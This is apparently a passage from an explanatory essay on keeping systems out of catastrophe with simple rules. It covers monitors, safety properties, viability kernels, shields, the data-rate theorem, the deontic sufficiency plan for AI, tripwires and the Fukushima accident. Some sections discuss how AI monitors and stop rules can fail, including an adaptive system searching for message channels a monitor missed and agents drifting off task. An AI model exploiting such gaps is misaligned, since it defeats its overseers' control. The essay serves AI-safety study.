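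Even with a good gauge, finding the cut-off by experiment can be dangerous. A designer could test the middle reading and then keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. Ashby points out that this method, at one question a second, would find a single atom in the visible universe in just over four minutes. But every test above the cut-off causes an accident. To have at most one accident, the designer must work up from the safe end one reading at a time, which could take about a thousand tests. If even one accident is too many, testing the real machine can't locate the cut-off exactly.

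Recognition can be hard even when the rule is short. Suppose the 1,024 readings come from ten sensors, each on or off. Under the rule "stop if sensor three is on", R has to check only one sensor. The rule "stop if an odd number of sensors are on" is about as easy to state, but R has to check all ten. If R knows nine of them and the tenth is equally likely to be on or off, R can only guess. Some yes-or-no questions can't be answered by any general method. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually halt.

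The right response to a natural gas leak or to carbon monoxide in a house is simply to leave, but the two gases differ in how easily people can notice them. Natural gas has almost no smell, so suppliers add a strong one, and anyone who notices it knows to leave. Carbon monoxide has no smell and can kill people without their noticing it, so they need a detector to know when to leave.

When dangerous cases share a remedy but no sign that the regulator can observe in time, they are hard to recognize even though the response is simple. A coarse target then reduces the number of responses the regulator needs, but hardly reduces how much the regulator must understand. For example, a reviewer who can only approve or reject a computer program may have to understand the whole program to find a hidden flaw.

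### An experiment with language-model judges

Experiments by Kumar and colleagues on language models that grade other models' output give some evidence about how much a regulator needs to see. One experiment used 300 responses that two language models had written to instructions from IFEval, a benchmark with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or format. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported defects in each response. The model that wrote the response then revised it once, and the program checked how many constraints it met. Kumar and colleagues varied how many of the constraints the judge could see. In a control, the writer received only an instruction to revise, with no report.

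| What the judge saw | Change in the share of constraints met |
|---|---|
| No constraints | −12.0 points |
| 63% of the constraints, chosen at random | +4.2 points |
| All the constraints | +4.8 points |
| No judge, only an instruction to revise | +5.9 points |

A judge given 63% of the constraints helped nearly as much as one given all of them, which fits the idea that a partial model can be enough. But on these responses, even the judge given all the constraints did no better than the control. The writer still had the original instruction while revising, so it could find some of its own mistakes. On the full set of 1,080 responses, the gain was 3.8 points with the judge that was given the constraints and 2.5 with the control, but Kumar and colleagues don't claim this is a real difference.

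Reports from the judge that saw no constraints made the responses worse. On the full set, writers who received these reports fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, whereas writers who received no report fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had flagged 185 even though the response already met them. The other 146 broke as side effects of edits aimed at something else.

This comparison is better evidence about recognition than about requisite variety, which Kumar and colleagues present it as testing, because they changed what the judge could see and not the range of reports it could write. In another test, they let the judge keep seeing the instruction and changed the form of its report. A score from 1 to 5 gave a gain of 3.6 points, and free text gave 5.9. An exact list of failed constraints from the checking program gave 7.4, although it used fewer distinct reports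 than any other kind of defect list. Accuracy seems to have mattered more than the variety of possible reports.

The comparison between showing the judge none, 63% and all of the constraints comes from a single run with one judge and one round of revision. Kumar and colleagues had intended to show half the constraints, and they presented the partial set in a different form from the full one. When they reran the condition that showed no constraints, the loss was 10.1 points rather than 12.0, so the 0.6-point difference between seeing 63% and seeing everything is probably noise. Meeting every constraint is closer to full steering than to avoiding disaster, so the experiment doesn't show how much a judge would need to see if its only job were to catch catastrophic errors.

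A separate experiment tested how much source material a judge needs to find factual errors. Given the whole source, the judge found 93% of the marked errors. Given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 91% and made slightly more false complaints. The judge could therefore work from a small part of the source, but a search of the whole source had to find the right sentences first, so part of the recognition problem moved from the judge to the search.

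### Hayek on prohibitions

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about law and government. *Principles or Expediency?* (Hayek, 1971) argues that people are most likely to achieve their aims if everyone can use their own knowledge for their own purposes, restrained only by universal rules of just conduct. Hayek thought these rules were generally prohibitions. In a passage reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek (2021), he says we need general principles because we can't know and evaluate all the consequences of our actions.

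Hayek's argument rests on how knowledge is spread through a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* repeats his example of tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, its price rises, and buyers can respond sensibly without knowing which happened. An authority that tried to direct tin to its best uses would need to know about all the uses, their alternatives and the state of the mines, but one that only forbids theft and fraud would not. It can leave most of the outcome to people who have the relevant knowledge, much as a regulator with a coarse target leaves most of the variety for something else to settle.

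A serious objection is that a prohibition may need little knowledge to follow because earlier generations already learned what to prohibit. Hayek relied on inherited rules, and *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs* notes that he accepted that their origin and purpose might not be clear to the people living under them. People had tried many arrangements over a long time and kept the ones that worked. In Ashby's terms, this selection supplied the design information, but it hasn't happened yet for a new hazard.

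American drivers burned leaded petrol for about fifty years before their government began to phase it out. It was already wrong to poison one's neighbours, but writing a useful prohibition required knowing how much harm the lead in exhaust fumes was doing. Hayek's comparison still holds, since choosing the best fuel for the whole country would have required the same knowledge of lead and a great deal more. But scientists took decades to establish how harmful the lead was, and people were exposed to it in the meantime. With a catastrophic hazard, there may be no time to learn this way.

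## Boundary constraints

A boundary constraint forbids a machine or an institution from entering some region of states or actions and restricts nothing else. Hayek's rules of just conduct are similar prohibitions for people. Computer scientists have worked out precisely what such rules can express, because they needed to prove that programs would never do certain things.

### Safety and liveness

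Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties a programmer might want to prove into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of his examples, a producer process puts messages into a buffer of limited size, and another process takes them out. The requirement that the producer never add a message to a full buffer is a safety property. A requirement that every message eventually get through would be a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

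Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as the set of runs that have it. *P* is a safety property if every run that violates it does so by some identifiable moment, after which no continuation can put things right. If σ is a run, σᵢ is its first *i* states and β is any continuation, then

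$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

*P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "the train eventually arrives" into the safety property "the train arrives by noon". Without the deadline, no delay is long enough to violate the property, because the train could still arrive. With it, we can tell at noon whether the property has been violated.

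A boundary constraint is a safety property because a run violates the constraint as soon as it enters the forbidden region. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that anyone is safe; for example, "the hospital never admits a patient" is also a safety property.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a courier must never damage the parcel (safety) and must eventually deliver it (liveness). Full steering usually includes both parts, but a coarse target keeps only the prohibitions.

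Explosions and escapes of dangerous pathogens fit this form well because each happens at a particular time. Gradual disempowerment fits it badly because "if people lose their influence, they eventually regain it" is a liveness property, and no finite record of events can show that such a property has failed. To turn it into a boundary, somebody has to choose a substitute with an observable limit, such as a ceiling on the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and that substitute may be too strict or too loose.

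### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) asks which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and operating-system security kernels work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It must decide from the steps so far, so it cannot wait to see whether something good happens later. It also observes only one run, so it cannot compare that run with what the program would have done in other circumstances.

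One of Schneider's rules is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. However complicated the program is, the monitor needs only two responses and one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file yet. That is close to the least variety a regulator can have. But the designer must identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An adaptive system may search for the ones the designer missed.

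Secrecy can't be checked from a single run, because whether a program's output reveals a password depends on whether a different password would have changed the output. Monitors meant to protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless messages. A rule against manipulating users would have the same difficulty if manipulation depends on what the user would otherwise have chosen.

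A monitor of this kind also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the user still waits too long. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The distinction matters for any catastrophe caused by inaction. Halting a hospital ventilator does not protect the patient, so a monitor that can only halt a system needs a safe state to leave it in.

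The result is discouraging for steering, because a monitor that can only stop a system can't make it act. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing it, but the seller can still stop work and never provide it. Researchers have since proved that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. But such a monitor has to select the right action to insert, so it needs much of the variety that a coarse target was supposed to make unnecessary.

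Monitors that halt a system are easy to combine. Forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, so two monitors together enforce both of their rules, and different people can add constraints at different times without consulting one another. By the same logic, a rule that forbids everything satisfies every safety property, so a designer cannot use the theory to tell whether they have forbidden too much.

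### The viability kernel

Schneider's monitor can stop a program between one step and the next. Most physical systems take longer to stop. A car heading towards a wall at 30 m/s and one metre away has not hit it yet, but no response can prevent the crash.

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built viability theory, which dates from the 1970s, around this problem. Given a set *K* of permitted states, the viability kernel contains the states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in *K* for ever:

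$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x \in K : \text{some course of action from } x \text{ stays in } K \text{ for ever}\}$$

If there are disturbances as well, the regulator needs responses that work for every possible disturbance, and the kernel shrinks. It may even become empty, in which case every path eventually leaves *K* and no amount of variety in the regulator will keep the system inside. At the other extreme, some states are like a car parked with its engine off: the system stays in *K* whatever anyone does, so the regulator can be idle.

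Suppose the moving car's brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which at 30 m/s is 900/12 = 75 metres. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels another 30 metres before braking, so the boundary must be 105 metres from the wall. Under a rule to brake fully at 60 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h, even with no reaction delay.

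The kernel's edge depends on the regulator as well as on the catastrophe. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres to stop without a delay and 142.5 with one. On a road 200 metres long, a driver who takes five seconds to react needs 225 metres even with good brakes, and so has no safe position at that speed. The target in every case is only to avoid hitting the wall, but a slow regulator can do that from fewer positions.

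Lamport's proof about the message buffer uses the same idea. Suppose the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its check and is about to add a message. The buffer is not yet overfilled, but the next step will overfill it. Lamport therefore adds the stronger condition that the buffer must still have room at that point in the program. He then shows that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

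When a system has a finite number of states, we can compute the kernel by deletion. For example, a toy car moves along a track of squares that ends at a wall, at a speed of zero to three squares a turn. Each turn, the driver raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and the car then moves at the new speed.

- On the first pass we delete speed 3 with no free squares or one free square ahead, and speed 2 with no free squares, because the car hits the wall even if the driver brakes.
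- On the second pass we delete speed 3 with two free squares ahead, because braking leads to speed 2 with none.
- A third pass deletes nothing, and what remains is the kernel.

This works for a toy car but soon becomes impractical. With 100 values for each variable, two variables make 10,000 states and ten variables make 10²⁰. For large systems, engineers usually settle for a smaller region that they can prove safe. This restricts the system more than necessary, but erring in that direction doesn't endanger lives.

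Kernels also don't combine as neatly as Schneider's monitors. A driver at 30 m/s who is 60 metres from an obstacle can't stop in time, but she could change lanes. If there is a lorry in the next lane, she can avoid it by staying where she is, but she can't avoid both the lorry and the obstacle. Two constraints that are each easy to satisfy may be impossible to satisfy together, so someone has to check the whole set.

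### Filters that wait for the edge

Once engineers know a safe region, they can put a filter between a complicated controller and the machine. The filter passes on the controller's commands until the machine's state nears the edge of the region, then intervenes.

The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple one that engineers trust. The simple controller takes over when the state reaches the edge of the region from which it can still recover. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software had a second controller built on the older control laws of the 747. Some F-16 fighters have a ground-avoidance system with the same logic, which continually calculates whether an automatic pull-up would still clear the terrain and takes control only when it can't wait any longer. It has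 saved pilots who had lost consciousness.

A shield does this for systems with discrete states and moves, using a table like the one for the toy car. At speed 2 with three free squares ahead, it would block acceleration because that would leave the car at speed 3 with no free squares. Braking and holding speed both keep the car inside the kernel, so the shield lets the controller choose between them.

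Control barrier functions are the continuous version. The designer defines a margin *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and then limits how fast the margin may shrink. For the car without a reaction delay, *h* is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Suppose the rule is that *h* may fall by at most half its current value per second. If *v* is the speed and *a* is the acceleration, the rule becomes

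$$a \le 6\left(\frac{h}{2v} - 1\right)$$

For a car travelling at 30 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 125 m | accelerating by up to 6.5 m/s² |
| 135 m | 60 m | keeping the same speed, but not accelerating |
| 105 m | 30 m | braking by at least 3 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 m | braking at the full 6 m/s² |

If the controller's command is within the limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that complies.

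None of these filters needs a model of the controller. The formula for the car would be the same even if the controller were a neural network with billions of parameters. This is about the best support engineering offers for coarse targets, because it shows that a regulator with very little variety can protect against a controller with a great deal. Each filter does need timely measurements, a reliable account of how actions change the margin, and a working fallback. Physics provides that account for a car, but nobody has anything like a stopping-distance formula for an AI agent that writes software or negotiates contracts.

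Wang and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. A monitor would make the agent replan when it approaches the edge of the region that counts as on task, and a slower process would redraw that region after repeated violations. This suits an agent that wanders off its assignment, but not a catastrophic boundary, because the first violation may leave no chance to make corrections.

### The data-rate theorem

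A filter also has to keep up with the system. Ashby's table describes one disturbance and one response, but many systems have to be regulated continually. In some, such as a pencil balanced on its point, small deviations grow unless they are corrected.

Suppose each deviation grows by a factor *L* between one step and the next, and noise then moves the state by up to *W* in either direction. At each step the regulator receives one of *N* possible signals about the state. If it knows that the state lies somewhere in a band of width *w*, the best signal can narrow this to a band of width *w*/*N*. By the next step the narrower band has grown to *Lw*/*N*, and the noise adds 2*W*. The width settles down when

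$$w = \frac{L}{N}w + 2W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{2W}{1 - L/N}$$

This has a finite, positive solution only if *N* is greater than *L*. When deviations double at each step, the results are:

| Signals (*N*) | Narrowest band the regulator can hold |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2*W* |
| 4 | 4*W* |
| 3 | 6*W* |
| 2 | none |

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, give the formula for two signals and a growth factor below two, and note that no regulator can do better. The other rows follow from the same volume argument.

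Here, coarsening the target from a band of 2.2*W* to one of 6*W* reduces the number of signals the regulator needs from 20 to three, or from 4.3 bits per step to 1.6. Widening the band further saves nothing more, because two signals cannot hold a band of any width indefinitely. If *L* is 10, the regulator needs at least 11 signals, and even with 11 the band is 22*W* wide.

A wide boundary mainly delays failure for a regulator below this floor. With *L* = 10 and only five signals, the uncertainty at least doubles at each step and then grows by another 2*W*. Even if the regulator starts out knowing the state exactly, a boundary 1,000*W* wide can fail on the ninth step. Making the boundary a thousand times wider delays the possible failure only to the nineteenth step.

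The same arithmetic applies to a regulator that checks less often. If deviations double at every step and the regulator checks only every tenth step, they grow 1,024-fold between checks, and the regulator needs at least 1,025 signals to choose from at each check. An overseer with only "carry on" and "correct to the left" would have far too few. A stop button can still work if pressing it ends the growth of the deviations, because the theorem applies only while the system remains unstable.

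Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), the earliest results showed that quantised control can keep a single unstable variable bounded if and only if the data rate exceeds log₂ *L* bits per step. Tatikonda and Mitter extended this to systems with several variables, where the rate must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all the growth factors above one (the magnitudes of the system's unstable eigenvalues). For a system with three independent directions and factors of 4, 2 and ½, the regulator needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step, because the shrinking direction adds nothing to the requirement. Nair and Evans showed that the same rate is the threshold for keeping the mean-square deviation finite when noise is unbounded.

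Keeping an average finite is a weaker guarantee than keeping the state within a boundary, and the difference matters when crossing the boundary is catastrophic. Kostina and colleagues prove that a controller can keep an average of this kind finite, even with unbounded noise, if its number of signals is the whole-number part of *L* plus one. Their controller normally operates as if the state is within a certain range, and checks this from time to time. If a large shock has pushed the state outside, the controller stops acting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the state again. This is efficient for a machine that can survive an occasional excursion. But if shocks of every size are possible, extra signals can't stop the state from sooner or later crossing any fixed line. A designer can then only make the crossing unlikely during the period that matters.

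### When a wide boundary removes the floor

So far the growth factor has been the same at the edge of the band as in the middle. That holds for linear systems but often fails for nonlinear ones. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that for nonlinear systems, stabilising the state at a point and keeping it within a set are fundamentally different problems. For example, a ball on a small hill in the middle of a deep bowl needs constant correction to stay on the hill, but the sides of the bowl keep it inside without any correction, so the coarse target requires no regulatory variety.

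Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asked for the lowest rate of feedback that would stabilise a given nonlinear system. For continuous time, Fritz Colonius and Christoph Kawan introduced invariance entropy, which gives the question a form close to the set cover problem of the butler and his bottles. Take a permitted set *Q* and a period *T*. Let *r*(*T*) be the smallest number of control plans, fixed in advance, such that every starting state has at least one plan that keeps it in *Q* throughout the period. The entropy is the long-run growth rate

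$$h(Q) = \limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\log_2 r(T)$$

If the number of plans doubles every unit of time, the entropy is one bit per unit of time. For the ball in the bowl, "do nothing" works from every starting state for any length of time, so the entropy is zero. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) describes entropy as the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep the system inside *Q*.

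The usual definition lets the state stray outside *Q* by an arbitrarily small distance, and a stricter version doesn't. Yao (2026) shows in the preprint *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* that the two entropies can differ even when both are finite, a question that had been open for more than fifteen years. In Yao's artificial system, the starting state contains an endless list of left-or-right instructions, one for each unit of time. *Q* is so thin that the control has to follow every instruction exactly. There are 2^*T* possible lists for the first *T* units, and each needs its own plan, so the strict entropy is one bit per unit of time. But the effect of each mistake on the state fades exponentially with time. If the designer tolerates an error of a thousandth, only the first seven instructions matter, and 128 plans are enough however long the system runs.

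Yao built this system to settle a mathematical question. It shows that enforcing a boundary exactly can itself require an ongoing supply of information, even when nothing in the system is unstable, though not how common such cases are. A designer who sets the boundary slightly inside the point where catastrophe begins, and tolerates small crossings, may need far less information than one who allows none.

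Whether a coarse target avoids the data-rate floor therefore depends on what happens near the boundary of the catastrophe. An epidemic slows down by itself, but only once many people have had the disease, which may be well past the point anyone would accept. Self-copying software might spread until it runs out of vulnerable computers. In both cases the growth has a limit, but it lies beyond the boundary, so the regulator must either work at least as fast as the floor requires or stop the growth early.

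### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the closest idea in AI safety to the thesis that a coarse target is enough ("deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden). David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed it as part of a plan for using powerful AI safely. The plan's designers would specify the absence of catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than everything that humans value. This would give people time to work on the harder problem of human values.

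The hypothesis concerns a detailed mathematical model of the world. Dalrymple supposes that finite stretches of the model's future have features humans can understand, each scored zero at best and negative when things go wrong. If all the scores stay near zero, we can be reasonably confident of a high probability of existential safety. He also supposes that we can feasibly keep them there with technology within scientific reach.

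The features concern finite stretches of time, so they can describe safety properties but not open-ended liveness properties. The feasibility claim is that the viability kernel isn't empty and that a regulator can keep the world inside it. Someone could accept either half of the hypothesis and doubt the other, since we might know how to describe a catastrophe without being able to prevent it, or have adequate means of prevention but no usable description.

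Dalrymple's example is that you don't need to understand music to protect your hearing, because you can keep the sound below 80 decibels. It is a good example, but people had to study hearing loss before they could choose that limit. The limit also protects only hearing, so it would still allow a quiet voice to read out instructions for a poison.

For a more general limit, he looks to work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, meaning the divisions that separate a living thing or a group from its surroundings. An AI system might be safe if it never forced its way across them. This approach would probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Omitting cancer is consistent with a coarse target, but it is more worrying that gradual disempowerment might not cross a boundary either, since people would hand over their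 decisions willingly. Surgery does cross a boundary, so the rule would need an exception for consent, which is much harder to measure than sound levels.

The plan relies on these features for a few weeks, until people find a better solution, and relying on them for decades would be much riskier. The short period makes the requirement easier to meet, since a boundary that must hold for two seconds allows more states than one that must hold for ever. But a temporary boundary also needs to leave the world in a state from which whatever comes next can still work. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall 70 metres away is safe for the next two seconds, but by then it is ten metres from the wall and too close to stop.

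In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the engineering behind this approach. In the programme's original design, an AI system would propose a solution with a proof that it meets a safety specification within a mathematical model. A separate gatekeeper would check the proof before anyone used the solution. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper could be far simpler than the system it checked. The proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate, so the programme looked first to applications such as electricity grids, where engineers can already measure frequency and voltage and know their safe limits.

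## Tripwires and shutdown

Engineers protect electricity grids with tripwires, which are preset conditions that trigger preset responses. If a fallen tree or a lightning strike sends too much current through a power line, a relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the line. The breaker has only two positions, and the relay doesn't need to identify the fault, because few faults matter once the line is dead.

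A stop like this needs so few responses because it moves the system into a safe state, where it does no serious harm and needs little further regulation. Ashby observes that many systems run down to the same resting state from a range of starting states. If the resting state is acceptable, he counts this as a simple form of regulation, since it reduces the variety of the starting states to the smaller variety of the end state. If a machine can be in any of 1,024 states, and cutting its power always leaves it in the same resting state, the stop removes ten bits of variety. The choice between stopping and continuing carries at most one bit, and friction and gravity account for the rest of the reduction.

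The regulator therefore needs less variety because a safe state exists, and hardly at all because there is a switch. A driver who has pulled over can turn off the engine and walk away, but a pilot who turns off the engines in mid-air still has to glide, find somewhere to land and land safely on the first attempt. Even when a safe state exists, the system has to be stopped while it can still reach that state. The driver doing 30 m/s at 60 metres from a wall can no longer stop in time.

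### The vetoer

If nobody knows where the safe state is, the regulator can search for it. Ashby's random searcher keeps changing state while its input is bad and stops when the input turns good. He calls it a "vetoer" because it rules out every resting state except the acceptable ones. It looks like a very simple regulator because its input has only two values, but this description leaves out two drawbacks.

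The regulator needs many states. If it has only a few, or can't get from some of them to others, it may circle forever among settings that include bad ones. Ashby says we can make this risk as small as we like by giving the regulator plenty of states and many routes between them. In his homeostat, a machine that reset its own connections until it became stable, the variety came from a published table of random numbers. A relay with two positions decided whether to draw new settings from the table, and Ashby compares it to a tap on the flow of variety.

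The vetoer also passes through bad states while it searches. If a fraction *f* of its settings are acceptable and it picks at random each time, it needs 1/*f* tries on average, and all but the last are bad. That means an average of 1,023 bad settings if one in 1,024 is acceptable, and one if half are. A coarse target that accepts 99.9% of settings makes the search very short, but one search in 1,000 still starts with a catastrophe.

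Searching in order is quicker than searching at random. In one of Ashby's exercises, someone looks for a particular card in a pack of 52. Turning the cards over one by one takes 26.5 looks on average, while replacing each wrong card and reshuffling takes 52. But both methods, like the baker's experiments with bread, fail if a bad state can't be undone. A stop avoids the search only because its designer found the safe state in advance.

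### Learning from small errors

The vetoer gets its information from the outcome, as every error-controlled regulator does. Ashby's book explains that such a regulator can't be perfect, because the better it controls the outcome, the less information it receives about disturbances. A thermostat, for example, can respond to a cold flask only after the water around the flask starts to cool. If the thermostat kept the temperature exactly constant, it would receive no information about flasks and couldn't respond to the next one.

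In practice this often doesn't matter, because harm comes in degrees. A land animal goes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and if it turns back to water halfway, it is uncomfortable but survives. Small errors supply the information that prevents large ones, but an explosion gives no such warning.

A tripwire for catastrophe must therefore monitor a variable that changes before the catastrophe happens. Ashby's example is a mouse that reacts to the threat of the cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. The variable must change early enough for the response to finish, and it must be connected to the disaster in question. An alarm on a reservoir's water level, for example, gives no warning of poison in the water.

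The response may also have to work without practice. Ashby found it hard to think of an example of regulation that acts only once, but suggested an observatory preparing for a supernova. Its director has to list the possibilities, such as where in the sky the star might appear and whether by day or night, and check beforehand that the observatory could cope with each. People who design a tripwire against a catastrophe have the same job, but they have more to lose if their list is incomplete.

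### When every response must succeed

Most regulators act many times, so Ashby distinguishes the outcome of a single response from the Grand Outcome, the result of the whole series. How the single outcomes combine depends on what is at stake. One win from three lottery tickets makes a good Grand Outcome, but one acquittal in three murder trials makes a bad one for the defendant. When each disturbance threatens death, the Grand Outcome is good only if every response succeeds.

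Suppose a stop has a 0.1% chance of failing each time somebody needs it, and the failures are independent. The chance of surviving 1,000 trials is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For a 90% chance of survival, the failure rate must be no higher than about 1 in 9,500, which is hard to establish by testing. If a stop works in all of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 9,500 would take about 28,000 tests without a failure. Engineers can test a relay that many times, but not the shutdown of a national payment system.

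These figures assume that each trial is independent. If the 0.1% were instead the chance of a design flaw that makes the stop fail every time, the chance of surviving 1,000 trials would be 99.9%, because a stop that worked once would always work. Random wear in the parts gives roughly the 37% figure. Anyone who quotes a failure rate should say which kind of failure it measures.

### False alarms

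A tripwire can also stop a system that was in no danger. Suppose a hazard arises in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, and the tripwire catches 99% of hazards but also goes off in 1% of safe episodes. A million episodes will include about 100 hazards and 999,900 safe episodes. The tripwire will stop the system about 99 times for a real hazard and about 9,999 times in safe episodes, or about 100 false stops for each true one.

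Obeying such an alarm can still be right. Only about 1% of the alarms are real, so stopping is worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more harm than about 100 stops, as most would. But the people who run the system see the disruption from stopping every week and hardly ever see the benefit. After 50 alarms, an operator has a 61% chance of never having seen a real one. Managers are likely to ask for a less sensitive tripwire or for permission to ignore it, and AI developers who write their own stop rules will feel the same pressure.

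Something like this happened on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig whose explosion in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people in 2010. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers had prevented the general alarm from sounding automatically because they didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as accepted maritime practice.

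Raising a tripwire's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more hazards. Suppose that the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 99% to 90%. The table compares this change with a design that uses four independent sensors at the original sensitivity and stops the system when at least two go off. The last column assumes that every missed hazard is a catastrophe.

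| Tripwire | False stops per true stop | Missed hazards per million episodes | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 101 | 1 | 37% |
| Loosened | 11 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Two of four sensors | 6 | 0.0004 | 99.96% |

The loosened tripwire avoids about 9,000 false stops, but it cuts the chance of getting through a million episodes without a catastrophe from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 22,000. Requiring agreement between sensors does better on both counts. This is good news for coarse targets, because a better tripwire requires better information but no more responses. But the gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent, and a power failure or a shared design flaw can make all four wrong at once.

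### Fukushima Daiichi

Nuclear reactors have carefully designed tripwires. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, three of the six reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running. Sensors detected the ground motion and shut all three down automatically, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* gives the trip level at Unit 1 as a horizontal acceleration of about 14% of gravity, or a vertical one of about 10%. The control rods were fully inserted within a minute. All eleven reactors running at four plants in the region shut down, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

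The control rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material already in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reprints a US Department of Energy handbook, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. For a reactor that was running at 1,000 MW, 7% is 70 MW, and even 1% can boil away around 16 tonnes of water an hour. *Reactor Operation Summary*, a reprint of another of the department's handbooks, gives slightly lower figures of 5 to 6% at first and less than 1% after about an hour.

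A reactor that has stopped is therefore not yet safe. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's owner, TEPCO, gives the goal as cold shutdown, in which the reactor water is below 100 °C. Reaching this state requires injecting water, lowering the pressure and removing heat, and most of the equipment for this at Fukushima needed electricity.

The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami that ran up to 14 or 15 metres came over sea walls built for 5.5 metres. Of the plant's 13 emergency generators, only one, an air-cooled machine on higher ground, kept supplying power. The other twelve failed together because the same water flooded their cooling pumps and electrical panels. If each had had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance of losing all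 twelve would have been one in a trillion. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, and the operators had no procedure for losing both generator and battery power.

Unit 1 had a cooling system called an isolation condenser, which could run for eight hours without pumps. It started automatically six minutes after the earthquake and cooled the reactor so fast that the operators turned the condenser off, as their procedures required, to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress. After that they switched it on and off to control the cooling, and they last turned it off three minutes before the power failed.

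A second tripwire then seems to have made things worse. If a condenser pipe breaks, a detection circuit closes the valves to keep radioactive steam from escaping. The designers had arranged for the valves to also close if the circuit lost its battery power. More than two and a half hours after the blackout, some of the indicator lamps came back on, and the operators saw that a valve they normally left open had closed. They inferred that the power failure had produced a false signal of a broken pipe, so they reopened the outer valves. But the steam that showed the condenser was working soon stopped, probably because valves inside the containment had closed too. According to the IAEA's technical volume, investigators had not confirmed the position of those inner valves.

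*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls this arrangement "fail-dangerous" in the circumstances. Closing the valves was the safe response to a leak but disastrous during a loss of cooling. Each tripwire was designed to reach a different safe state, and the designers had not allowed for a situation in which one ruled out the other.

The staff now had to improvise. They planned to cool Unit 1 with a diesel fire pump, but it didn't work. It took them four hours to find the right water inlet among the debris and get a fire engine to it. At first the engine delivered one tonne of water at a time and drove back for more. A continuous supply began more than 17 hours after the blackout. Other workers spent much of the night and the next morning trying to release pressure from the containment, partly by opening valves by hand in a highly radioactive building. By the following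 afternoon they had laid a seawater line and temporary power cables, but within minutes an explosion damaged both. At Unit 3, the operators turned off a pump they feared was about to fail, then found that they couldn't open the valves its replacement needed, so the core went without cooling for seven hours.

The cores of all three reactors melted, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Shutting the reactors down had required one bit of information and had taken a minute, but keeping them safe afterwards required days of varied, skilled and dangerous work for which the plant had not prepared.

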